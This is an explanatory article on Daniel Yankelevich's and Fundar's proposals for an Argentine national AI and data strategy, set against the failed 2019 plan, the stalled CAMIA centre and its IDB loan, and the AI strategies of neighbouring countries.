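# Daniel Yankelevich's proposals for an Argentine national artificial intelligence strategy

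## Yankelevich and Argentina's AI plans from 2018 to 2023

Daniel Yankelevich is an Argentine computer scientist and a principal researcher at Fundar, a public policy research centre in Buenos Aires. He and his colleagues there have argued for a data strategy for the Argentine state (2023) and for a national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy (2025) under which the country would develop AI as well as use it. Before the 2025 proposal, President Mauricio Macri's government (2015–2019) wrote a national AI plan, which never took effect. President Alberto Fernández's government (2019–2023) designed an applied AI centre and obtained a foreign loan to pay for it, but left office before the centre could open.

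Yankelevich came to policy from computer science and business. He studied at the Latin American School of Information Technology in Argentina, earned his doctorate at the University of Pisa and did postdoctoral work at North Carolina State University. According to Fundar's profile *Daniel Yankelevich* (2020), he was a founding partner and chief executive of Practia, a group of consulting and information technology companies working across Latin America. He has also advised the Sadosky Foundation, which is linked to the science ministry, on technology transfer (moving research results into companies). He directs the Data and Business programme at Torcuato Di Tella University.

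Three technical terms recur in the Argentine debate. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can build on. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts an existing model's parameters to suit a particular task or sector. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. Few companies can afford the compute and data needed for the largest foundation models, but fine-tuning takes much less of both. That difference is central to *Oportunidades para la Argentina en la cadena de valor de la IA* (Luvini, Juara and colleagues, 2025), which Yankelevich wrote with four Fundar colleagues. The article is also the main source for his view of the earlier plans.

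### The 2019 plan

Work on a national plan began under Macri in 2018. In a slide presentation that August, *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2018), officials compared the approaches of six countries, including Canada, China and France. They divided the work into thirteen themes, one of which was financing, with a working group for each. The timetable ran to 2030 and listed budget approval as a separate milestone between the presentation of the plan and the first stage of its execution.

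The finished document is the *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* of the Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología (the 2019 plan, for short). Its stated ambition was to make Argentina the regional leader in AI by 2030. It has eleven strategic axes:

- talent
- data and public-private cooperation
- supercomputing
- research, development and innovation
- AI in the public sector
- AI in the private sector
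- effects on work
- ethics and regulation
- international ties
- an innovation laboratory
- communication

Financing had lost its place as a theme of its own and survived as a subheading in the research chapter.

Each axis has a vision, a set of objectives and a list of targets, many of them with numbers. Some examples:

- On data, the ministry promised a manual of standards for designing databases, five yearly congresses to show the benefits of using data, and ten half-yearly training sessions for particular sectors.
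- On supercomputing, it wanted one centre for AI research with 2 petaflops of capacity (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, in single precision), agreements with two cloud providers, and AI computing equipment at ten institutions around the country.
- On training, it aimed at 1,500 professionals and 110 specialists with an education in AI, new university degrees, and programming and AI in the compulsory school curriculum of all 23 provinces.
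- In the public sector, it planned to standardise every database that the national administration had marked as a priority, to run four pilots during 2020, and to complete ten further projects in 2020–21, half of them for internal management and half for services to citizens.

The targets vary in quality. Anyone could have checked whether the supercomputing centre existed and how fast it was, but the data targets were mostly numbers of events to hold, and a government could have held all five congresses without releasing a usable dataset.

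The computing target also indicates the scale officials had in mind. Yankelevich and his co-authors mention 10²⁴ training operations as one way to distinguish a large model from an enormous one. A 2-petaflop centre running continuously at full speed would need about sixteen years to perform that many. It would have served for research and for adapting smaller models, but not for training a large foundation model. The ministry did not see this as a handicap, and argued that Argentina should bet on AI partly because the technology needed no great investment in complex infrastructure. That judgement has not held true for the largest models.

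To carry out the plan, the ministry relied on the executive board of the government's digital agenda, an existing body made up of several ministries. An AI Innovation Laboratory would operate under the board, with a director who would manage the work and report to it. A principal investigator would lead a committee of scientists, and a second committee would bring in unions, companies, universities and civil society. The laboratory was central to this arrangement but did not exist yet, and founding it was one of the plan's targets.

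### How the plan came about

According to the ministry, the consultation lasted nine months. Seven government bodies coordinated 32 working groups, in which more than 400 experts from 45 organisations and 82 companies took part.

The consultation was undisputedly broad, but participants criticised how the contributions were used. Yankelevich and his co-authors interviewed seven people from government, business and science for their article. Those who had helped draft the plan said that the choice of what went into the document looked random to them, and that they could not tell what criteria the drafters had used to choose between proposals. Aguerre and Levy had heard similar criticism for a 2022 evaluation of the plan, which Yankelevich and his co-authors quote at length. Their interviewees from the public and private sectors called the process arbitrary. People from civil society and science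 also objected that nobody had first asked what Argentina needed the technology for, and who should benefit. According to career officials and civil society figures, one person did practically all the coordination and writing.

All these are recollections from participants, some of whom presumably made proposals that were not adopted. Still, the same complaint appears in two sets of interviews, and the plan's description of its method gives the numbers of meetings and participants but no rule for choosing among their proposals.

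The Macri government wanted an AI plan partly for reasons of foreign policy. It was trying to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In November 2018 it approved a general digital agenda by decree, and said in the decree that doing so met the requirements for closer participation in the OECD. The AI plan is part of that agenda. Argentina also chaired the G20 in 2018, and in May 2019 it adopted the OECD's principles on AI together with the member countries. Having a written plan was therefore of some value to the government, whether or not anybody implemented it.

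### Was it ever a national strategy?

The government presented its national artificial intelligence plan on 6 December 2019, in its last week in office. According to Yankelevich and his co-authors, the ministry had asked for a specific item in the 2020 budget bill, but the item never materialised, and no administrative resolution gave the plan legal standing. No official Argentine website carries the text, which is available on the site of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Unlike other countries, which followed their first strategies with updates and progress reports, Argentina published nothing about its progress on any of the targets.

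Vercelli (2023), a researcher at Argentina's national research council who had no part in the Fundar work, reached a similar verdict two years earlier. In *Las inteligencias artificiales y sus regulaciones*, Vercelli described the document as a general report on AI titled as a plan, full of "could" and "should". He added that the plan never came up for public discussion and that the change of government quickly buried it. Vercelli and Fundar agree on that outcome. Calling the plan a report is a little harsh, since a mere report would hardly commit a government to four pilots in a given year.

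The OECD, however, credited Argentina in 2022 with a complete AI strategy, as Yankelevich and his co-authors report, and other publications have repeated this. The OECD's policy database entry for the *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* lists a plan running from 2019 to 2029, with a responsible ministry, six objectives and an estimated budget of 5 to 20 million a year in an unspecified currency. The entry has "None" under implementation mechanism and "No" under evaluation, and describes the plan as under review by the new administration. It was last updated in June 2023, when that administration had been in office for three and a half years.

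The two sides largely agree on the facts but apply different criteria for what counts as a strategy. To be listed in the OECD's database, a strategy needs a government text with aims, dates and a responsible ministry. The Fundar paper requires a binding government commitment, with an official publication, a legal act, funding and some record of the results.

Their standard is more useful for anybody who wants to know what Argentina has actually done, but they apply it somewhat unevenly. In the same article they compare the strategies of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay and accept all four as official, although they note that none explicitly assigns a budget. Uruguay had not settled who would govern its strategy either. A missing budget therefore cannot disqualify the Argentine plan. The better grounds for disqualifying it are that it has no resolution, it does not appear on any official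 site and, most importantly, the next government dropped it.

### What the Fernández government did

The Fernández government, which took office in December 2019, kept the plan as a "reference document" but neither updated it nor wrote another. Santiago Cafiero, the chief of cabinet, told the Senate in 2020 that the plan had no administrative structure and no approved budget, which was true, though the government could have supplied both. The pandemic also pushed other technology matters aside. As a further reason, former officials told Yankelevich and his co-authors that the government had decided to work AI into every sector's agenda, without a single plan to coordinate the efforts.

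Gustavo Beliz, the secretary for strategic affairs, created the government's first dedicated AI body in November 2021, nearly two years into the term. This Artificial Intelligence Programme was meant to support the government's Economic and Social Council. It led to the Centro Argentino Multidisciplinario de Inteligencia Artificial (CAMIA), which the government presented in April 2022 and discussed again at an international forum that June. In connection with these events, Argentina also joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative supported by the OECD.

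In the papers for the loan application, the consultants Tacsir and Tacsir (2022) found that nobody had the authority to coordinate Argentine AI and that little technology passed from research into production. CAMIA was meant to address both problems by combining knowledge of AI with knowledge of particular industries, offering companies solutions they could use, and coordinating an agenda on regulation. The designers looked at centres in Canada, Brazil, Uruguay and Chile, and recommended starting CAMIA inside an existing institution with enough autonomy, with seats for the private sector on its board.

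The money was to come from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). The government applied in 2022, and the bank approved a loan of 35 million dollars on 9 June 2023, according to the IDB's page for its *Support Program for Knowledge Economy Exports*. The loan was meant to increase exports from the "knowledge economy", which covers software, professional services, biotechnology and similar industries. Besides CAMIA, it was to fund three calls for projects, one for groups of companies and research institutions and two for strengthening AI research.

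The government's aims were deliberately modest. Shortly before the approval, the business newspaper El Cronista reported that the government wanted to understand how to program and apply systems like ChatGPT, not to build an Argentine version. Fernando Peirano, who headed the state agency for research and innovation funding (Agencia I+D+i), described two lines of work to the paper: better-funded university teaching and research in data science and AI, and tools that companies without AI specialists could use to export more. Officials also worried that people were leaving universities for business and Argentina for employers abroad, and that the country was too slow to replace them.

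In October 2023 the Agencia I+D+i opened the first call under the loan, *Convocatoria para la presentación de Ideas* (2023). It offered consortia grants of up to 320 million pesos for AI projects that might raise exports, with priority for logistics, mining, bioinformatics and agroindustry, and required them to cover 20 per cent of the cost. In another call that month, Agencia I+D+i (2023) set aside 1,575 million pesos over three years for networks of research groups in AI and data science. The agency extended the consortia's deadline to 20 December 2023. By then Javier Milei's government had taken office, and it awarded no grants.

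Other measures came from across the administration. Officials created a programme on transparency and personal data in the use of AI, though it was limited to observing and diagnosing problems. The Sadosky Foundation published a roadmap for data science in the public sector, and the Secretariat of Public Innovation launched TINA, a chatbot that answers citizens' questions over WhatsApp and the state's website. Yankelevich and his co-authors credit the Fernández government with taking the risks of AI seriously, more so than its successor. They also find its policy fragmented, and the timing of its efforts to coordinate supports this. The cabinet office did not set up an interministerial table on AI, whose tasks included designing a comprehensive strategy, until September 2023. The table first met on 9 November, a month before the government left office.

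### The loan since 2023

According to the Fundar article, by January 2025 the Milei government had spent none of the loan and announced no plans for it. In a draft resolution, the Cámara de Diputados' *Proyecto de Resolución* (2025), members of Congress proposed asking the cabinet office about the state and execution of this loan and three others.

The loan has since been at least partly revived. The IDB lists it as in implementation and published an amendment to the contract in November 2025. In February 2026 FONARSEC, a fund within the same agency, issued the *Convocatoria de Economía del Conocimiento con aplicación de I.A* (2026), a new call for consortia under the loan. It offers 10 million dollars in total, with up to 3 million in the first stage, enough for six projects at the maximum of 500,000 dollars each. Applicants again contribute 20 per cent.

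This is a modified version of the October 2023 call. It keeps agroindustry and mining among the priorities, adds energy and health, and drops logistics and bioinformatics. In 2023 the agency listed public and non-profit science institutions first among the possible members of a consortium. FONARSEC now requires each consortium to include at least one company, allied with other companies or with public bodies. That puts less weight on the link between research and industry, the weakness the loan was supposed to fix.

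The bank's page for the loan lists its status but not how much has been disbursed, so it is hard to tell how much money has reached anyone. The original term was five years, and about half of it had passed when the new call opened.

A year before that, Yankelevich and his co-authors had argued that three governments in a row ignored or contradicted their predecessors' initiatives and then failed to carry out their own, while each also wavered internally. The charge of ignoring predecessors cannot apply to Macri, who had no earlier AI plan to ignore. It fits the Fernández government, which shelved the 2019 plan, and the Milei government's first year, when CAMIA, the loan and the call all came to a halt. The 2026 call is a partial exception, since it continues, late and in altered form, an instrument designed under an earlier government. The strategy itself was not carried over. In September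 2025, seven years after the slides of August 2018, the Milei government advertised for consultants to draft strategic guidelines for AI, to be paid from a different IDB loan, in the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' *Invitación a Presentar Expresiones de Interés*.

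## Data and AI in the state: proposals of 2023 and 2025

Fundar's later work starts from the question of who in the government should be responsible for data, whereas the 2019 plan's data targets were mostly events to hold. *Hacia un Estado Inteligente* (Luvini, Dias and colleagues, 2023) proposed a data strategy for the national administration two months before the Fernández government left office, and addressed it to whichever government came next. Yankelevich, then Fundar's director of data, wrote it with four co-authors. The 2025 article on AI returns to the state's data because AI systems for public services depend on it.

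### The case for a data strategy

The Argentine state is one of the country's largest producers of data, but each agency keeps its own. Yankelevich and his co-authors say this is because data rank low among political priorities, no office is in charge of a national strategy, and agencies make little use of the legal tools they already have. Agencies therefore duplicate each other's work, and their systems often cannot exchange information. In 2019 the national auditor counted 2,781 different computer systems in the national public sector. By Fundar's count, only 10 of the 513 offices in the national administration had any responsibility for storing data at the level of undersecretary or above.

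The authors want an "intelligent state", which they define as one that knows, remembers, reasons and puts its plans into action. Remembering, for example, means that an office does not ask people for a birth certificate that the state already has. As an example of a state not knowing its population, they cite the emergency family income, a payment made during the pandemic. The government planned for about 4 million households but received 13.4 million applications, of which 8.9 million met the requirements.

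That is a huge error, but sharing data between agencies would probably have corrected only part of it, because the payment was largely for informal workers, who appear in few records. The paper also cites a World Economic Forum estimate that sharing public-sector data brings benefits of 0.1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, a range too wide to be much use in estimating the benefit to Argentina.

### Who would be responsible

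The 2023 document compares three ways of organising data governance, meaning the rules and responsibilities for collecting, keeping, sharing and protecting data. Britain and Spain each have a single chief data officer. Brazil and the United States each have a council with a data officer from each ministry. Australia and Thailand use an agency outside the central administration. In practice the models overlap, and New Zealand divides the responsibility among several roles.

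According to the paper, the model matters less than whether the people in charge have power over the rest of the government. British auditors found that the UK's structures failed because they lacked support across departments. Thailand changed its chain of command so the data agency answered directly to the prime minister. Brazil gave council seats to the tax agency and the social security institute, which had plenty of data and influence but remained reluctant to share their data once on the council.

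The authors recommend that Argentina appoint a national data officer. The officer would head a new structure directly under the chief of cabinet, with backing from every ministry through either a central office or data representatives. Fundar and CIPPEC, another Argentine policy research centre, had made a similar demand in a joint manifesto a month earlier (Fundar and CIPPEC, 2023). CIPPEC's *Gobernanza de datos para la transformación digital del Estado* (2023) also found that nobody coordinated the use of data centrally and that ministries had no contact points for it. The two centres were working together, so this is not independent confirmation.

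The choice of the chief of cabinet is not entirely new. According to the document's account of the law, that office set up an interoperability programme in 2008, a digital agenda working group in 2009 and a national system of public data in 2013. It later absorbed the Ministry of Modernisation. The office was at roughly the right level of the hierarchy, but after fifteen years of this work the state still had the problems the document describes. A data officer would need something these earlier efforts lacked, such as control over technology budgets, and the document does not say what powers the officer would have.

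### The rules that already exist

Argentine law both restricts and requires the sharing of data. A 1968 law protects the confidentiality of the information people and companies give the statistical system, another law protects tax returns, and Law 25.326, passed in 2000, covers personal data. But a 2016 law gives the public access to government information, and decrees from the same year required ministries to draw up plans for opening their data and to exchange public information with any public body that asked for it. A 2018 decree required agencies to connect their systems through a module called INTEROPER.AR.

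Agencies follow these rules unevenly. They make very limited use of INTEROPER.AR, whereas the electronic document system GDE, introduced in 2016, stayed in use through changes of government and became central to the state's daily work. Yankelevich and his co-authors do not explain the difference. Officials probably use GDE more because they cannot move a file without it, whereas they can do their daily work without sharing databases.

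They conclude that the new data structure should first make better use of existing law. The joint manifesto had gone further, asking for a new legal framework that would promote exchange and avoid duplicate rules and procedures. Agencies were already ignoring a decree that required them to connect, so the more modest approach seems right.

### What the specialists said

The authors interviewed experts who had led data projects in the national government, and drew on testimony and documents from the Red de Daterxs del Estado, a network of public employees who work with data. The network also held meetings with questions and surveys. The document does not give the number of interviews, and people who work with data can be expected to want more priority for data. Their complaints are specific enough to be useful all the same. The authors arrange them into eight lines of work, in a tentative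 order of priority:

| Line of work | What the specialists reported | What the authors propose |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Political and organisational obstacles keep data policy low on the agenda | An autonomous, stable structure and a long-term plan that includes the provinces |
| Diagnosis | Agencies have overlapping aims and few protocols, and do not know what data the state holds | An assessment of each agency, and a catalogue of who produces and who uses each kind of data |
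| Technical capacity | Skilled staff leave for private companies | A review of existing skills and of public-service training |
| Credibility | Official statistics must be impartial and of high quality | Open data and compliance with the access to information law |
| Data culture | Awareness has grown, but fragmented databases limit analysis | No separate measure |
| Security and privacy | The state has suffered repeated breaches | Protection in proportion to the sensitivity and risk of the data |
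| Exchange | Systems differ and lack a common language | Rules, protocols and ethical principles for sharing |
| Continuity | Officials change and no long-term plan guides them | An agreed structure that outlasts governments |

The management structure comes first, while work on skills and security can proceed in parallel. The authors also want agencies to classify their data early, because officials often refuse to share data on privacy grounds even when it is not personal. Three of them later wrote a manual for this, *Guía práctica para la clasificación de datos* (Kunst, Luvini and Dias, 2025).

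Fundar's roadmap has no dates or costs, and apart from the data officer it rarely specifies who should do what. The Gobierno de Chile's *Plan de Acción de la Estrategia de Datos del Estado* is more developed, with a responsible body, an expected completion date and a status for each action. For instance, the finance ministry had until the end of 2024 to issue a circular on the ethical use of AI in the public sector, and the plan marks this as done. Fundar calls its document a starting point, which is fair, but a government could adopt all eight lines and be no easier to hold to account than under the 2019 plan.

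### From collecting data to using them

In their 2025 article, Luvini and colleagues divide the path from raw data to a useful result into five steps: collection, storage, quality control, processing and use. They mention a tool that predicts who will get into trouble in a snowstorm. If trained on data from another country, it cannot be used in Argentine Patagonia without local data and adjustments. The example shows how a failure in an early step affects the later ones.

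Suppose the developers collected their records in a country where most of the people who needed help were pensioners living alone in towns. They store the records safely, and quality control finds nothing wrong because it checks for duplicates, gaps and impossible values. The records are accurate, but they describe a different population. During processing, the model learns that age and living alone predict a need for help. When a Patagonian emergency office runs it on local residents, the model ranks the town's pensioners at the top and a young family on a remote sheep farm near the bottom, even though the family heats with firewood and their road is blocked.

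Rescue teams would go to the wrong houses first, and the office might not notice the error. To check the list or adapt the model, it would need records of who had needed help in earlier storms. Perhaps those records exist, but on paper in a dozen town halls or in a spreadsheet on one official's computer. In that case somebody collected the data, but the process failed at the storage stage.

### The state as an intelligent user

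Yankelevich and his co-authors find that some national and provincial offices in Argentina still manage their files on paper, and others keep critical data in spreadsheets. AI projects in government have been isolated, have not scaled up and cannot be repeated elsewhere. Some knowledge is also lost when a new administration changes the structure and goals. The article includes no count of the offices or list of the failed projects, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are.

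Their remedy is for the state to become an "intelligent user" of AI, one that understands what a tool can and cannot do and what effects it may have. For a government, this means being able to choose and buy suitable tools, use them properly and train staff. They want the state to do this quickly to set an example for the rest of society, but not as a substitute for the use of AI in companies. They also want one actor to keep projects going, preserve what people have learned and extend the solutions that work, instead of promoting one project after another.

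The article does not name that actor. The national data officer proposed in 2023 is the obvious candidate, but the two proposals are in tension. A chief of cabinet can give a data officer authority over ministries, and the next chief of cabinet can abolish the post. An agency outside the central administration would be harder to dismantle but easier for ministries to ignore. In 2023 the specialists asked for autonomy and stability, which favours an agency, while the article's reading of Thailand and Britain favours an office near the centre of power. A law could partly protect such an office, but neither text proposes one.

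### Could such a state adopt AI quickly?

The 2025 article says that AI needs orderly, digitised, good-quality data, but also that a state without such data should adopt AI quickly. Whether that can work depends on the kind of AI. The best recent evidence comes from the provinces, which run schools, hospitals and police.

Groisman, Peralta and Picollo (2026), in *No solo IA en Gobiernos Provinciales de Argentina*, surveyed the 23 provinces and the city of Buenos Aires for CIPPEC between August 2025 and February 2026. They searched official websites, received completed self-assessment questionnaires from 10 governments and spoke to officials from 20 provinces. They counted an AI project only if they could confirm it through an official document, a government website or an official. Salesforce, which sells AI software, paid for the study.

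Of the 24 governments, 23 have an office for innovation or modernisation. Only 10 mention data governance in their official rules, sometimes in a single article of a broader text. Nine have a system for exchanging data across the whole administration, but the exchange often depends on whether each office is willing to share. Some officials used the term "Frankenstein systems" for their software, which had grown through years of unplanned additions.

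Nevertheless, the researchers found 29 AI projects in 12 jurisdictions, 23 in operation and 6 in development or testing. So governments can start using AI before they have put their data in order, as Yankelevich and his co-authors hoped. Groisman and colleagues also do not treat the three levels of their maturity scale (institutions, then data and staff, then AI) as a strict sequence. A government can start with one process that has well-managed data while other areas lag behind.

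Most of the systems in operation, however, are chatbots, which need little government data. An assistant that explains how to renew a licence needs up-to-date public instructions rather than linked records from several ministries. Mendoza's early warning system for school dropout, which CIPPEC helped to develop, is more demanding because it combines attendance, performance and school histories. The snowstorm tool would be harder still, because perhaps nobody has collected the data it needs. A quick start is realistic for chatbots, but it will not by itself produce the data that the other systems need.

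The survey also includes an exception to the claim that public AI projects never spread. Prometea, a system from the city of Buenos Aires that drafts legal opinions, is now used in other provinces. But the survey mostly records that systems exist and rarely measures whether they improve a service, so it cannot show how many of these governments are intelligent users.

The shortage of staff is harder to solve. All ten governments that answered the questionnaire rated the lack of specialists as an obstacle of medium or high importance. Seven had data analysts and five had people hired specifically for AI, but none of them thought they had enough. Without such staff, a government can still buy AI but will struggle to evaluate it. Nineteen jurisdictions have training programmes, and at least nine offer AI courses for public employees, but short courses do not make up for the loss of engineers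 to better-paid jobs. For this reason, the province of Buenos Aires now pays its computer staff a bonus.

### Data sharing and privacy

Security was weak in the same ten governments. Nine had backup systems, but only two classified and separated sensitive data, and only two used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Governments that volunteer for a survey on innovation are probably not the worst prepared, so the other fourteen may well do worse. Connecting databases under these conditions would let a single breach expose much more data.

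The 2023 document summarises Law 25.326 as forbidding the use of personal data without consent, which is stricter than the actual law. Article 5, in the text of BPN's *Ley 25.326*, requires free, express and informed consent but exempts data collected for the state's functions or under a legal obligation, so a tax office does not need taxpayers' permission to keep their returns.

The law is less clear when a second agency wants the data. Article 4 forbids using data for purposes incompatible with the original one, while article 11 allows state bodies to pass data directly to each other as far as their respective duties require. For example, the snowstorm tool would work better with the medical records of people who depend on oxygen at home, which hospitals collected to treat them. Using the records to save the same patients in a storm is arguably compatible with that purpose, but using them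 to train a general model for predicting health costs is much more doubtful.

The proportionality principle in the 2023 strategy does not settle such cases, because it concerns how strongly to protect a dataset, not who may reuse it. The strategy would also put the official who promotes sharing under the chief of cabinet. The agency that enforces Law 25.326 is attached to the same office and, although it is formally autonomous, the arrangement calls for some care. For example, the pensioner Carmen Torres Abad objected to a 2016 agreement under which the social security agency shared its records with the government's communications office, which was also under the chief of cabinet. Fierro Rodríguez (2026), in *La oda de la Corte Suprema argentina por la privacidad*, presents the Supreme Court's response to her case as a defence of citizens' privacy.

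The law therefore allows agencies to share non-personal data more widely, and to share personal data when the receiving agency needs them for its own duties. Much of the sharing Fundar wants falls into these two groups, which is a good reason to classify data before connecting databases. The law dates from 2000 and gives little guidance on AI trained on records from several agencies. Argentina is still debating how to replace it, the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales reports in *Protección de datos* (2026). One proposal before Congress is the bill in the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Protección de los Datos Personales* (2026).

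## The 2025 proposal: from using AI to developing it

Luvini and colleagues consider four conditions necessary for a country to develop AI as well as use it: good data, infrastructure, trained people, and research and development. They argue for an industrial policy in which the state helps Argentine companies that already build products on other people's models move into harder, more valuable work.

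They finished the article in January 2025, and the journal Revista Estado y Políticas Públicas published it later that year. Besides the seven interviews, which are mostly about the history of Argentine policy, they used earlier studies of AI value chains and the national strategies of four South American countries. They give no figures for Argentine companies' earnings, exports or employment at each stage of the chain, so their claim that the harder stages are worth more is based on the literature and their own judgement.

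### The three links

A value chain is the sequence of activities that takes a product from its first inputs to the customer. The 2025 proposal simplifies the AI value chain to three links, though it notes that the borders between them are blurred in practice.

| Link | Infrastructure | Data | People | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base technology, including foundation models | Very large compute | Very large volumes | Highly qualified AI specialists | Close ties to science |
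| 2. Adapting and improving existing models | Much less compute, but still AI equipment | Smaller sets, above all from the sector concerned | People who know AI and people who know the sector | Close ties to science |
| 3. Building models into finished software | No advanced compute | No large volumes | Technical staff, not necessarily AI experts | Little dependence |

One of the 2025 proposal's examples of the second link is a model specialised in clinical data. Suppose a team in Rosario wants to make one that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis code. A foreign company has already completed the first link by training a base model on a large amount of general text. The base model reads Spanish well but makes mistakes with local drug brands and one hospital's private shorthand.

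The team collects 50,000 discharge notes, removes the patients' names and has doctors check the codes. It fine-tunes the model on most of the notes and keeps the rest to measure errors. Then it tests the model at a second hospital, where doctors use different shorthand. This work requires rented compute, AI engineers, doctors with time to spare and a legal right to use the records. In the third link, a software company connects the model to the hospital's record system. When a doctor writes a note, the program displays a suggested code, which the doctor accepts or corrects.

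The software company could have skipped the middle step and paid for access to the foreign model. That would have been cheaper, but any competitor could do the same, and the model's owner could raise the price or start selling the feature itself. The adapted model gives the Argentine companies something that others cannot easily copy, which is the attraction of upgrading, the proposal's term for moving to more complex and more valuable links.

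Upgrading has a risk that the 2025 proposal does not discuss. Next year's general model may read the notes better without fine-tuning than this year's adapted one. The team's model would then lose its advantage, but the team could still use its checked notes and its test at the second hospital to evaluate or adapt the newer model. Better access to good sector data may therefore be a safer policy goal than a larger number of adapted models.

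### Why not build a foundation model?

Yankelevich and his co-authors place Argentine companies in the second and third links, though they name none. They see only research institutions as able to contribute to the first link, at an experimental scale. They mention reasons for a national foundation model, such as privacy, security and better Latin American Spanish, but conclude that very few companies anywhere have the resources to compete.

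The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, apparently after spending far less than its rivals, which suggested that Argentina might be able to afford to build a good model too. According to a footnote in the 2025 proposal, there was not yet enough evidence that barriers had fallen, and competing still took large investments.

They were right about the barriers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken the 2-petaflop centre in the 2019 plan more than fifty years. But DeepSeek let anyone download the model, which gave Argentine companies a better base to adapt. Its success therefore strengthens the case for the second link.

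The 2025 proposal does not discuss sharing the cost of a base model with other countries. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with support from institutions in Argentina and elsewhere in the region. One aim of Latam-GPT is to limit the biases found in models made by American companies.

In *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Argentina's foreign ministry set out to do the same kind of analysis by identifying the links in the AI value chain and quantifying the production and money that flow through them. Such figures would also help test Fundar's argument.

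### Talent as a stock and a flow

The 2025 proposal's sharpest criticism of the Milei government is that its cuts to universities and research reduce the flow of newly trained specialists. Companies can go on hiring from the stock of specialists the country already has, so the problem isn't apparent for some years.

The article has no numbers for this, but an invented example, which is not the authors', makes the delay easier to see. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI specialists. Each year 8 per cent of them leave, for jobs abroad, other work or retirement, and 80 new ones join. The stock stays at 1,000. Now suppose only 40 join. After one year the stock is 1,000 − 80 + 40 = 960. After *t* years it is

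500 + 500 × 0.92ᵗ

which is about 830 after five years. It tends to 500, the level at which the 8 per cent who leave are equal to the 40 who join.

If a president halved the intake at the start of a four-year term, about 86 per cent of the specialists would still be there at the end of it. Recovery would be just as slow. If a later government restored the intake to 80 after the fifth year, closing half the gap would take more than eight further years.

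The real position could be worse, because the number of new specialists each year depends on how many there already are. According to the proposal, many of the technical teachers at private universities and training institutes studied at the national universities. If the intake were always 4 per cent of the current number of specialists, instead of a fixed 40, that number would shrink by 4 per cent a year and never level off.

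The argument is sound, but its practical importance depends on how many specialists Argentina has and how quickly they leave, and the authors estimate neither. Keeping specialists may matter as much as training them. If lower pay raised departures in the example from 8 to 12 per cent a year, the number of specialists would fall towards 667 even with the full intake of 80. AI tools could offset some of the loss by letting each specialist do more, but someone would still have to teach the next generation.

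### Research and the cuts

The authors value research groups partly because they train people and keep teachers up to date, but also want them to do more for companies. Argentine computer scientists tend to write papers rather than develop products because papers count for more when they compete for posts and scarce grants. The authors would change these incentives, including the rules, pay and benefits at CONICET, the national research council. They would also give intermediaries such as the Sadosky Foundation a larger role in connecting researchers with business.

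They also want a reference centre that hires the best specialists and works with scientists abroad. CAMIA would have filled part of this role. Their model is Chile, which has CENIA and hosts a laboratory of the French computing institute Inria.

They criticise the Milei government for cutting university and CONICET budgets and the pay of teachers and researchers, but give no figures for these cuts. They write that between 2016 and 2022 the research funding agency, Agencia I+D+i, gave a total of 320 million pesos to AI work at 17 academic centres and also supported AI products by 82 companies and individual developers. By January 2025, they write, this support had fallen to nothing.

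That is no longer accurate, since the agency's fund FONARSEC opened a new call in February 2026. The old peso total is also hard to interpret. The authors do not mention adjusting it for inflation, and in October 2023 the agency was offering the same amount, 320 million pesos, to a single consortium.

The government's case for the cuts is mainly fiscal. Milei vetoed bills to raise university funding in October 2024 and September 2025, arguing that they would endanger the balanced budget and that Congress had not said how to pay for them. Congress overrode the second veto. The fiscal argument deserves some weight in a country where inflation had so reduced the value of research grants. It is weaker for AI research because the sums are small. The whole IDB loan is 35 million dollars. A government can also balance its budget without cutting specialist training first, and the paper's point about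 the delay is a reason to look for other cuts before that one.

### The neighbours' plans

Yankelevich and his co-authors support their priorities by comparing the national AI strategies of Brazil (2021), Chile, Colombia and Uruguay (all 2024). All four include measures to bring AI research closer to business, teach the public about AI and expand university courses.

Chile's strategy is the most precise. The science ministry coordinates 14 ministries and other bodies, every action has at least one responsible body and an end date, and officials check progress every six months. The actions include grants for joint projects between universities and industry. Colombia also has specific research targets and a system for monitoring them, while Brazil and Uruguay have more general aims. Only Chile has concrete measures on infrastructure, including a study of supercomputing.

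The paper treats this agreement as a sign that research and training matter for AI development. This is weak evidence, because governments borrow from each other and from the same international guidelines. Many of the planned actions had also not started, so comparing the plans of Argentina's neighbours does not establish whether they work.

The statement that none of the four strategies had an explicit budget was also out of date for Brazil. In July 2024, six months before the proposal was finished, the Brazilian government presented a new plan, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, with about 23 billion reais for 2024 to 2028. That was roughly 4 billion dollars, more than a hundred times the IDB loan to Argentina, although the total includes credit and private money. Citing the new plan would have strengthened the proposal's case by showing that a neighbour had set a budget for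 its aims.

Argentina ranked sixth of 19 countries in CENIA's 2025 Latin American AI index, with 52.98 points. Chile scored 70.56, Brazil 67.39 and Uruguay 62.32. Colombia and Costa Rica were only slightly ahead of Argentina. García Taboada, Orellano and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *Consulta exploratoria a expertos para reflexionar sobre estrategias de IA en Argentina*. They note that Argentina received some credit for the 2019 plan because the document officially exists, but lost points because it was never updated.

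### What other experts would put first

García Taboada and colleagues, most of them at Austral University, also asked specialists what an Argentine strategy should contain by 2035. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and each round builds on the last. Of the 321 people they invited, 37 answered the open questions in the first round and 30 answered the second. Twenty of those 30 were academics and only two worked in government.

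The experts' first priority was a national strategy drawn up with companies, universities and civil society. The others, in order, were:

- better internet access
- retraining for workers
- training for teachers
- training for public officials
- digital health infrastructure
- help for small companies to adopt AI

The Austral panel therefore agrees with Fundar that Argentina needs a strategy and that poor links between government, universities and business hold the country back. But its seven priorities are mostly about spreading the use of AI. They don't include research or a goal for moving Argentine companies into harder stages of the value chain.

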